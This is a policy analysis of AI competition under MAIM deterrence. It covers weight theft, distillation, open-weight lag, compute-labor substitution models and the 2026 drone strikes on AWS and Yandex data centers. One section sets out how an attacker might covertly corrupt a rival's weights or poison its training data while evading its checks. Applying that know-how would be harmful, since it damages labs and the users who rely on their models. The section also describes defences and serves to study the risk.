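Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert damage to a training run. But the two affect the pace of AI in opposite ways, because theft gives a second country the model, while covert damage is meant to slow the first. This difference is a problem for MAIM. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to observe and sabotage each other's projects. SL3 roughly meets both requirements, while a laboratory that reached SL5 would be much harder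 to sabotage covertly.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Through distillation, a competitor can gain part of a stronger model's ability without stealing its weights. The competitor sends the model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs no access beyond the service that the owner sells to the public.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models. Denain and Wu mention a larger campaign that Anthropic has since disclosed, in which MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, more than DeepSeek or another Chinese company, Moonshot, had taken. At an invented price of five cents each, 13 million exchanges would have cost $650,000, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development compute in about a year.

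These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the follower gained. Denain and Wu reason that a company that can copy would need fewer experiments, so final training runs would take up a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits that prediction, but without its Hailuo models the figure falls to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's and not far from OpenAI's. Epoch AI is also skeptical that copying lets a company with little compute keep up. Followers still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and the leaders can copy from them too, especially when the followers publish their models.

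Distillation gives a follower another reason not to attack. If it disabled the leader's service, it would lose the answers it trains on, which would add to S, the attacker's own delay. A follower that learns mostly from the leader can stay close behind but can't easily overtake it.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can realistically delete these open-weight models because people all over the world have copies. A laboratory that lost all its own weights could use an open-weight model instead, which limits how far behind it would fall. The availability of these models also limits how much a thief can gain by stealing a laboratory's weights.

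Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points represents almost seven months. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 had a similar lag. It scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model listed by Epoch AI to exceed that score. The margins of error are several points wide, so a lag of four to seven months is the safest reading.

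A laboratory that lost all its weights could therefore download a replacement model the same day and use it for research while retraining its own. The replacement would be worse at some tasks than at others, and a model trained on a leading model's answers may look better on benchmarks than it is in practice. Even so, the laboratory would lose months of progress rather than years.

A stolen model helps the thief only to the extent that it is better than the models anyone can download. If that advantage is four to seven months, stealing the best American model would not close the eight-month gap in the example. The advantage would grow if the leading open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, stopped publishing their weights, which a government would probably make them do if it came to see its country's models as weapons.

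### Damage that nobody notices

An attacker might instead corrupt the weights, either by altering them directly or by altering the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They argue that it could work because training outcomes are hard to predict, so a laboratory may blame a disappointing model on its own mistakes.

Hidden damage can delay a project longer than open destruction because the owner doesn't start to recover until the damage is noticed. Suppose restoring a clean copy and repeating the lost training takes one month. An obvious deletion would then cause a one-month delay. If the staff instead build on a damaged model for four months and spend another month finding the cause, the total delay could be six months. That is an upper limit, since they would keep much of what they learned from other experiments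 during the first four months. Recent backups would not help, because they would contain the same damage.

Corruption is easiest to detect in a finished model. A laboratory can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file, store it separately, and later check whether the file still matches. Fingerprints help less during training, when the weights are supposed to change. Staff then depend on older checkpoints, which they can test one by one until they find the last good one. They also compare the model's progress with forecasts based on smaller runs, so they should notice an unexpected shortfall.

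The attacker therefore has to do enough damage to slow the rival, but not so much that the rival's tests reveal it. A small flaw could remain hidden for a year without affecting when the rival reaches the capability. A large flaw would cause more delay, but the rival would probably find it sooner. Suspicion alone could also delay the rival, because a laboratory that learned someone had interfered with a run might stop to check every dataset and model, including those the attacker never touched.

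Training data is harder to check than stored weights because so much of it comes from outside the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft would isolate incoming data until automated tests and human reviewers had cleared it, which would slow the laboratory even when nobody was attacking it.

The attacker would have trouble measuring how well its tampering had worked. It can count ruined buildings in satellite images after a missile strike, but after tampering it would have to judge from a rival's secret test results whether the project was late and whether the sabotage was the reason. A government that needed to know D before committing to a race or a war could not rely on such an operation.

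There is little public evidence on any of this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such sabotage is possible, but they don't document a case against an AI laboratory. One of the few known incidents occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. ByteDance denied that its commercial models were affected and called reports of the damage exaggerated. No report has linked a foreign state to the incident. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed, and a laboratory that discovered one would have good reasons not to disclose it.

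## Researchers, algorithms and data

A laboratory that lost its chips and every copy of its weights would still have its researchers, and probably its code and training data. Whether it could stay ahead depends on how much research its researchers can do with few chips, and on how much of their knowledge the rival already has.

### Where a laboratory's methods survive

Many of the main ideas behind current models are in published papers, which no attacker can destroy. Code is as easy to copy as weights, so the knowledge most at risk is what researchers remember but never wrote down.

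Many of the techniques used to train a leading model come from outside the company that trains it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training, that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3.

New methods can spread within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method, and other groups reproduced parts of it within weeks. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In mid-2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Chinese models have trailed American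 ones by about seven months on average, but Chinese companies also have far fewer chips, so missing knowledge probably explains only part of that lag.

An attack on a laboratory's methods would achieve little, because the laboratory could relearn most of them from its own staff, from published work and from people it hired from elsewhere.

### Training data

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and the nonprofit Common Crawl offers a large archive of it to anyone. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

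A laboratory's private data would be harder to replace. It includes licensed archives, demonstrations by paid experts, records of how customers use the models, and practice tasks with automatic grading. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Private data is becoming more important. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Laboratories already rely more on data that their models generate, and producing that data again would take chips.

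Backups protect all of this as effectively as they protect weights. But a strike that took a laboratory's service offline would cut off new data from its customers, which backups cannot replace.

### How far researchers can make up for lost chips

Economists describe research output with a formula that combines compute and labor:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is the compute available for research, L is research labor, and a is the weight on compute. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimizing laboratory will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute. At an elasticity of 1, the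 formula becomes K^a·L^(1 − a).

If a is 0.5 and K, L and Y all start at 1, destroying 90 percent of the compute reduces K to 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output falls to 1/(0.5 × 10 + 0.5), or about 18 percent of its original level. The table repeats this for other losses and elasticities. In its last column, the rival that was 12 months from the capability works for a year with a tenth of its compute and then gets all of it back. For simplicity, this leaves out growth in compute.

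| Elasticity | Output after losing 50% of compute | After losing 90% | After losing 99% | Rival arrives (attacker arrives at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% | Month 21.8 |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% | Month 20.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 30% | Month 18.8 |

The elasticity hardly matters if the laboratory loses half its compute. After a 90 percent loss, it decides who arrives first.

The earlier examples assumed that ten times as much compute makes research five times faster, and that losing 90 percent makes it five times slower. This is equivalent to setting the elasticity to 1 and the weight on compute to 0.7 in the formula. The fivefold figure is little more than an informed guess. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who suggested the same figure but qualified it with "maybe" and "or something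 like that".

Even if the guess about adding compute is right, the effect of losing compute is uncertain because it depends on the elasticity. If ten times the compute yields five times the research output, a 90 percent loss of compute leaves 11 percent of output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 37 percent at an elasticity of 2. The earlier examples used 20 percent, which lies between these figures, so their delays could be too short or too long.

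### What the estimates say

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from what laboratories buy. They gathered 27 yearly observations of wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and estimates of compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. On this measure the elasticity is 2.58, so the two replace each other easily.

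To find out whether an idea will work in its next model, a laboratory may need an experiment nearly as large as that model, and models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which they took to be proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

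The two results differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this means they were replacing people with it, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it means they had no good substitute for them.

With equal weights on compute and labor, a laboratory that loses 90 percent of its compute in an attack keeps 46 percent of its research output if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but only 10 percent if it is zero.

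We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests that research used far more compute than training, not less. The error would matter only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case both estimates could be off, especially the second, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changes.

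Both authors have since joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly give some teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff or twice the compute. Ho and Whitfill also argue for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress but leaves this limit out of its model.

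Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a middle case in which r is −0.2, which means an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If compute and researchers have equal weights, losing 90 percent of compute would leave 28 percent of research output.

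None of these figures comes from a sudden loss of compute. Laboratories had years to adjust as compute became cheaper, but a strike would interrupt their researchers in the middle of projects designed for large clusters. The elasticity is probably lower in the first months after a strike than in the long run.

### Whether better algorithms need large clusters

Researchers have often found new methods with little compute. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, reports training its models on a single machine with eight chips.

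The compute used to develop such innovations has been growing, and if the trend in Barnett's data continues, a typical one would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A leading laboratory would still have far more than that after a severe attack. OpenAI had roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, so a 90 percent loss would have left it with about 110,000. But Barnett counts only the experiments in the original papers, which leaves out most failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, as well as anything American laboratories kept secret.

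Using a new method may take far more compute than inventing it. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this estimate by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. These experiments, combined with estimates from other studies, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

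Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at reaching a better one. They extrapolate an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data explain 88 percent of the gains they reconstruct for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, their models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the extrapolation is very long.

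A laboratory that lost 90 percent of its compute would return to roughly the scale of 18 months earlier, since the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Its current methods would still work well at that scale. The loss would show later, when new methods were worthwhile only on larger clusters. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for this dependence on large clusters. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large clusters because they expected to have them, and researchers with few chips would look for different methods.

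Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could therefore accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train the frontier model. If a laboratory uses the saved compute to train a bigger model, its experiments have to grow as well, and it can't run more of them than before.

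That objection is weaker when the goal is a fixed capability, as in the test for reversing a lead, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, including threefold for pretraining and tenfold for the whole process. A laboratory that lost 90 percent of its compute would need about 25 months at the threefold rate, or a year at the tenfold rate, to make up the loss through better algorithms alone. Both times assume that the strike doesn't slow the search for better algorithms, so they are probably too short.

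### Scientists and buildings in German universities

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 onward, and Allied bombing later destroyed many German university buildings. Because both losses came within a few years, they offer a rare chance to compare losing people with losing buildings. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied both in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016).

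Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980. Some departments lost more than half their scientists to dismissals and others lost none, and the bomb damage was just as uneven. He compared the change in each department's publications with how much it had lost. This is a reasonable test because neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on whether a department's research was already improving or declining.

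| Loss | Fall in output at first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Persisted until 1980 |
| 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961 |

Losing leading scientists did the most damage, because they had attracted other good scientists to the department.

This suggests that losing staff would set a rival back for longer than losing buildings, but the comparison is a poor guide to a contest that may last only a year or two. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, which is little evidence of how they were doing after six months. A mathematician can also work without a building more easily than an AI researcher can work without chips. German universities struggled to replace the people they had lost, whereas staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have recently grown two- to threefold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that lost 10 percent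 of its staff would return to its former size within two months, though without the same experience.

### Attacks on nuclear scientists

The best-known campaign against a country's scientists took place in Iran. Attacks killed four people connected with its nuclear program between 2010 and 2012, and another in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of its past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim responsibility at the time. In June 2025 Israel openly killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during its air campaign, according to its ambassador to France.

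The early attacks did not stop the program from growing. Iran had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed in early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived an attack in 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization the next year. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering higher enrichment, so his killing may have sped up the part of the program that makes nuclear fuel. Building a weapon takes different skills from enriching uranium, so the number of centrifuges doesn't show whether the killings delayed that work.

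Opinions differ widely on how much the 2025 killings delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Israeli ambassador, who had an obvious interest in claiming success, told the Associated Press that losing the whole group had set the program back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American nonproliferation diplomat, told the same agency that the designs would survive and the next generation of doctoral students could work out the rest. Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, so nobody can separate the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing.

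Such an attack would probably harm AI research less. Iran's weapons experts were a small, secret group with few outside sources of help. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and several companies know how to build similar models. Losing a few people with rare experience could still delay one laboratory, and fear could persuade others to resign or return to their home countries, but an attacker would struggle to predict either effect.

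### When the researchers run on chips

The formula has so far treated compute and labor as separate, so that a strike on data centers would leave every researcher at work. This separation is becoming less accurate because AI systems now do some of the research, and they need chips to run.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could support. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens per task gives 20 million AI researchers, and they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more compute to run than today's systems. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the chips, the company could run only a tenth as many AI researchers.

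The next table applies the formula, again with equal weights, to a 90 percent loss of compute when AI does different shares of the research labor.

| Elasticity | All labor human | Half done by AI | All done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 28% | 10% |

Once AI does all the research, the elasticity no longer matters, because compute and labor fall together. The laboratory could offset some of the loss by moving chips from customers to research, or by running its AI researchers more efficiently.

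The laboratories' own figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly, but none measures the share in this table. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. That figure counts all code equally, although some code matters much more than the rest. Anthropic also says, based on ratings by its own models, that the share of research and development work its AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. If AI did a quarter of all research labor, a 90 percent loss of compute would leave 28 percent of output at an elasticity of 1, compared with 32 percent if people did all the labor.

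Other measures rely on employees' own estimates. Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain from one 2026 model at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share, which may have been tiny.

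Automation could also help a laboratory recover. If AI improved itself fast enough, progress would accelerate without new chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so even if the fourfold productivity gain were real, it would amount to only 9 percent per point. The gain per point is probably rising, so self-sustaining acceleration could still begin soon.

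Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months if nothing else holds it back, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. Their calculation relies on estimates for three areas of AI research, and in two of them the margin of error includes values at which progress would instead slow down.

A strike would also greatly slow the start of the acceleration. In the model, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months. If research speed were proportional to the number of AI systems doing research, losing 90 percent of them would lengthen that to 45 months. Under the model's central estimate, speed rises more than proportionally with that number, so the first doubling would take more than nine years. New or reassigned chips would shorten both times, so a highly automated laboratory would depend even more on how soon it could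 get them.

Attacks on human researchers would matter less to such a laboratory. It could lose many of its staff and continue with copies of its AI researchers, as long as it still had the weights and enough chips to run them.

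## The 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

The delays in the earlier examples came from formulas, a simulation and guesses about how owners would react. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked real data centers. As far as is known, none of the attacks hit a cluster that was training a frontier model, so they are better evidence about how fast services recover than about a capability contest.

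### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iran began retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases, and its drones hit sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage in some places.

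To guard against the loss of a data center, Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Tom's Hardware explains that a region should keep running after losing one zone. Iran disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. The third kept working, though Nation Thailand reported indirect effects on some services. In Bahrain, Amazon lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

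The zones failed together because they were near each other. Amazon keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometers of each other so that they can constantly and quickly copy data between them. They are far enough apart that a fire or local power failure in one should not disable the others, but all three UAE zones were within range of the same drones, in a country that Iran was attacking.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a long failure in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03 percent. Now suppose instead that accidents never happen, but each year brings a 1 percent chance of a war in which the enemy has a separate 50 percent chance of disabling each zone. Each zone is safer than before, with a 0.5 percent chance of failure, but the chance of losing at least two is also 0.5 percent,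 about 17 times as high as when the failures were independent.

Amazon later admitted that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Multi-AZ services run in several availability zones at once. A laboratory that trained a model at several sites in one small country would have the same weakness.

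### What Amazon's customers lost

The damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article on MSN. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on September 15 Amazon announced the permanent loss of all data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. The company was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing equipment. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there is likely to last at least nine months.

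By then most customers had moved their work elsewhere by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach, according to an Amazon update quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. 404 Media reported that Amazon had advised customers in the first days of the war to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe. In Bahrain, Amazon began telling customers to leave after the first zone failed, and most had left before the second failed in April. They would not have had those weeks to move if both zones had been attacked at the same time.

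Nine months is therefore a fair measure of the damage to Amazon's Bahrain region, but not to its customers, because a customer with a recent backup could rent ordinary servers in Europe and carry on. Some customers had less freedom to do this. Reuters reported that the March outages disrupted some banking operations, and an Oracle executive told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that banks and similar customers may need regulators' approval before they can keep a backup abroad. He described a "digital embassy", a cloud system that a provider could move to another country in an emergency while the customer's own country kept legal control of it.

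Amazon's account of its losses covers general cloud services. An AI laboratory would also need spare AI chips, so the Gulf attacks do not show how long it would take to move.

The attacks also do not show that the American military lost any use of AI. Such a loss would have been a success by Iran's own standard, since Iran threatens companies that it considers complicit in American and Israeli military operations. Amazon's September updates and the Reuters reports on them mention no effect on military AI, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since neither Amazon nor the Pentagon would have much reason to announce one.

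### Iran's threats to other sites

Iran has threatened far more sites than it has hit. In late March its Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and G42, which leads the United Arab Emirates' largest AI project, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. That month the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and investors that support AI companies he considers involved in attacks on Iran.

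The most valuable of the threatened sites is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the cluster's location. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that it is near an air base outside Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would be about four times the size of the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026. The original plan put the whole campus on ten square miles. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising that plan because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase would continue at its present site with some added protection, but the rest would probably be split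 into a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains.

Iran may therefore have delayed later phases of the campus without hitting it. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect cost or timing, and G42 said that work was going as planned. OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of the campus eventually, but the Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company still had not signed a lease. OpenAI did not comment, so the reason is unclear.

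Elsewhere in the Gulf, companies have mostly kept building. EnterpriseAM found no broad work stoppages on AI projects worth more than $100 billion, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Some projects are late, but analysts blame worldwide equipment shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The Oracle executive said his company was still adding data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to meet demand. He was reluctant to say where they all were, in case "bad actors" found out.

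The attacks have had little effect on the contest between the United States and China. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which G42 and its partners were due to open in 2026, would add little more than 1 percent to the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch tracks. If later phases are delayed, American companies can install many of the same chips at home. The UAE has more at stake because it wants to be a world center for AI. It can still replace any chips it loses. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that an American rule lets G42 and a sister company buy advanced chips without an export license until April 2027. The UAE's difficulty will be persuading tenants and insurers that the next data center is safe.

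### Five Russian data centers in October

In late September 2026 Russia struck a data center in Kyiv. Ukraine described its own strikes the following month as a response to Russian attacks on its data sites. Ukraine trains no frontier models, so the Kyiv strike did not affect who leads in AI. The Ukrainian strikes, however, hit the two companies that dominate AI in Russia: the search company Yandex, which develops YandexGPT, and the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which develops GigaChat.

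| Date in October | Site | AI supercomputers there | What the owner reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Fire, complete shutdown |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | None of Yandex's three | Damage and disrupted services |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Galushkin | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | One planned for 2027 | Services normal |
| 18 | VK (social media), Leningrad region | None reported | Services normal |

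Yandex lost three of its five or six large data centers in four days (Reuters counted five, Meduza six). A source who knew its systems told the Russian news outlet The Bell that Yandex could lose one data center without critical consequences, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger core services. The outages roughly matched that description. People could not open photographs stored with Yandex or use its payment service in shops, and the pizza chain Dodo, whose systems ran on Yandex's cloud, could not take orders in its restaurants. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* also lists outages in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia.

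Sberbank said that all its systems were working normally after the Balakovo strike. Some Russian commentators concluded that it protected its sites better than Yandex did, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. A simpler explanation is that the bank did not yet depend on the Balakovo site. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as under construction, and Russian state media had reported that its supercomputer would start work in 2027. The bank's statement covered only its current services, so the strike could still delay its next AI cluster.

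### How Yandex restored its services

Yandex could not repair everything at once, so engineers in its payments business first made sure that customers could reach their money, then restored loans and transaction histories. Its taxi business let drivers accept rides by phone call and receive addresses by text message when connections failed.

By October 23 Yandex had restored access to 90.47 percent of customers' cloud data, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ*. Key services were working again by the end of the month. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives a later figure of 97.16 percent. Yandex confirmed that the other 2.84 percent was lost because the strikes had damaged equipment and the customers had no backups. Customers who had used Yandex's own backup tools lost nothing.

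Yandex's consumer file storage did better because it kept copies of each file at different sites. By November 30, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data and had found no file whose copies were all lost. Recovery still took weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then repair damaged pieces of files.

Yandex also opened a new cloud zone at a separate site. One of its managers said in early December that this took 13 days instead of the usual months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). A data center takes longer than 13 days to build, so Yandex must have had a suitable building available. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026) reports that, according to the Russian digital development minister, the company had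 moved key systems to reserve sites it had already prepared, and his ministry had helped it find more sites.

Yandex now turns on backups automatically when a customer creates a new virtual machine (a rented share of a server), though the customer can switch them off. It also added drone attacks to the events for which its user agreement excludes liability. Some Russian companies have looked for hosting in Kazakhstan instead.

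Yandex's three weeks to restore its main services is not directly comparable with Amazon's six months or more, because Amazon's figure refers to particular sites and Yandex's to services it could run from other places. The public figures do not show when the buildings at Sasovo and Vladimir will reopen. That may not matter to a company's customers, but whether it matters to a company that trains AI depends on where the chips are.

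### Whether the supercomputers survived

The strikes hit the sites of all three Yandex supercomputers, and for more than two weeks the company did not say what had happened to the machines. T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science outlet, interviewed four computing specialists, who were all convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza (2026) published T-invariant's article in English on October 15.

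The specialists based their argument on how Yandex cools its servers, using fans that draw in outside air, push it through filters and blow it across the racks. During a fire, the same fans can draw in smoke. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so particles that settle between the closely spaced contacts on a circuit board can cause short circuits. Other products of the fire can corrode the metal. A supercomputer could therefore fail without any flame reaching its hall. In the summer of 2026 Yandex had begun to introduce liquid cooling, which the specialists considered safer in a fire, but they doubted that it had converted all its sites.

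They thought cleaning the machines could take up to six months. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports that they expected replacing damaged chips to take years.

On October 26 Yandex said that the three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. They would again support its services and train language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

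Neither account is known to have been independently confirmed. The specialists inferred the damage from the cooling system without inspecting the machines. Yandex could inspect them, but it wanted to reassure investors and customers and to avoid telling Ukraine that the strikes had worked. It later acknowledged that customers had lost some of their data because of damaged equipment, so the attacks did ruin some hardware. The supercomputers may still have escaped damage if they were in a different hall or if someone had shut off the fans in time.

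Yandex's announcement that it had moved the machines is plausible, because they were small by 2026 standards. Their published peak speeds add up to about 70 petaflops, which corresponds to roughly 3,600 of the Nvidia A100 chips they use. Eight-chip servers holding that many chips would draw about 6.5 kilowatts each, or some 3 megawatts in total, which many existing data centers can supply. The largest AI site that Epoch tracks has about 400 times as much power. Its owner could also truck the chips away, but would have nowhere to power most of them.

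As far as is publicly known, Yandex had not said by early December that training had resumed. Its managers gave a broadcast about the recovery on December 2. If the machines from Sasovo were still off then, they had been idle for almost eight weeks.

Even if the machines were working, training may not have been back to normal. Yandex had been using some of its AI servers for both services and training. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that in September a Yandex executive described a system that runs users' requests on these servers by day and switches some of the servers to training at night, when traffic is lower. After the strikes Yandex probably had fewer idle servers at night. It seems to have put its paying users first, and a company that does this can restore its services by postponing its research.

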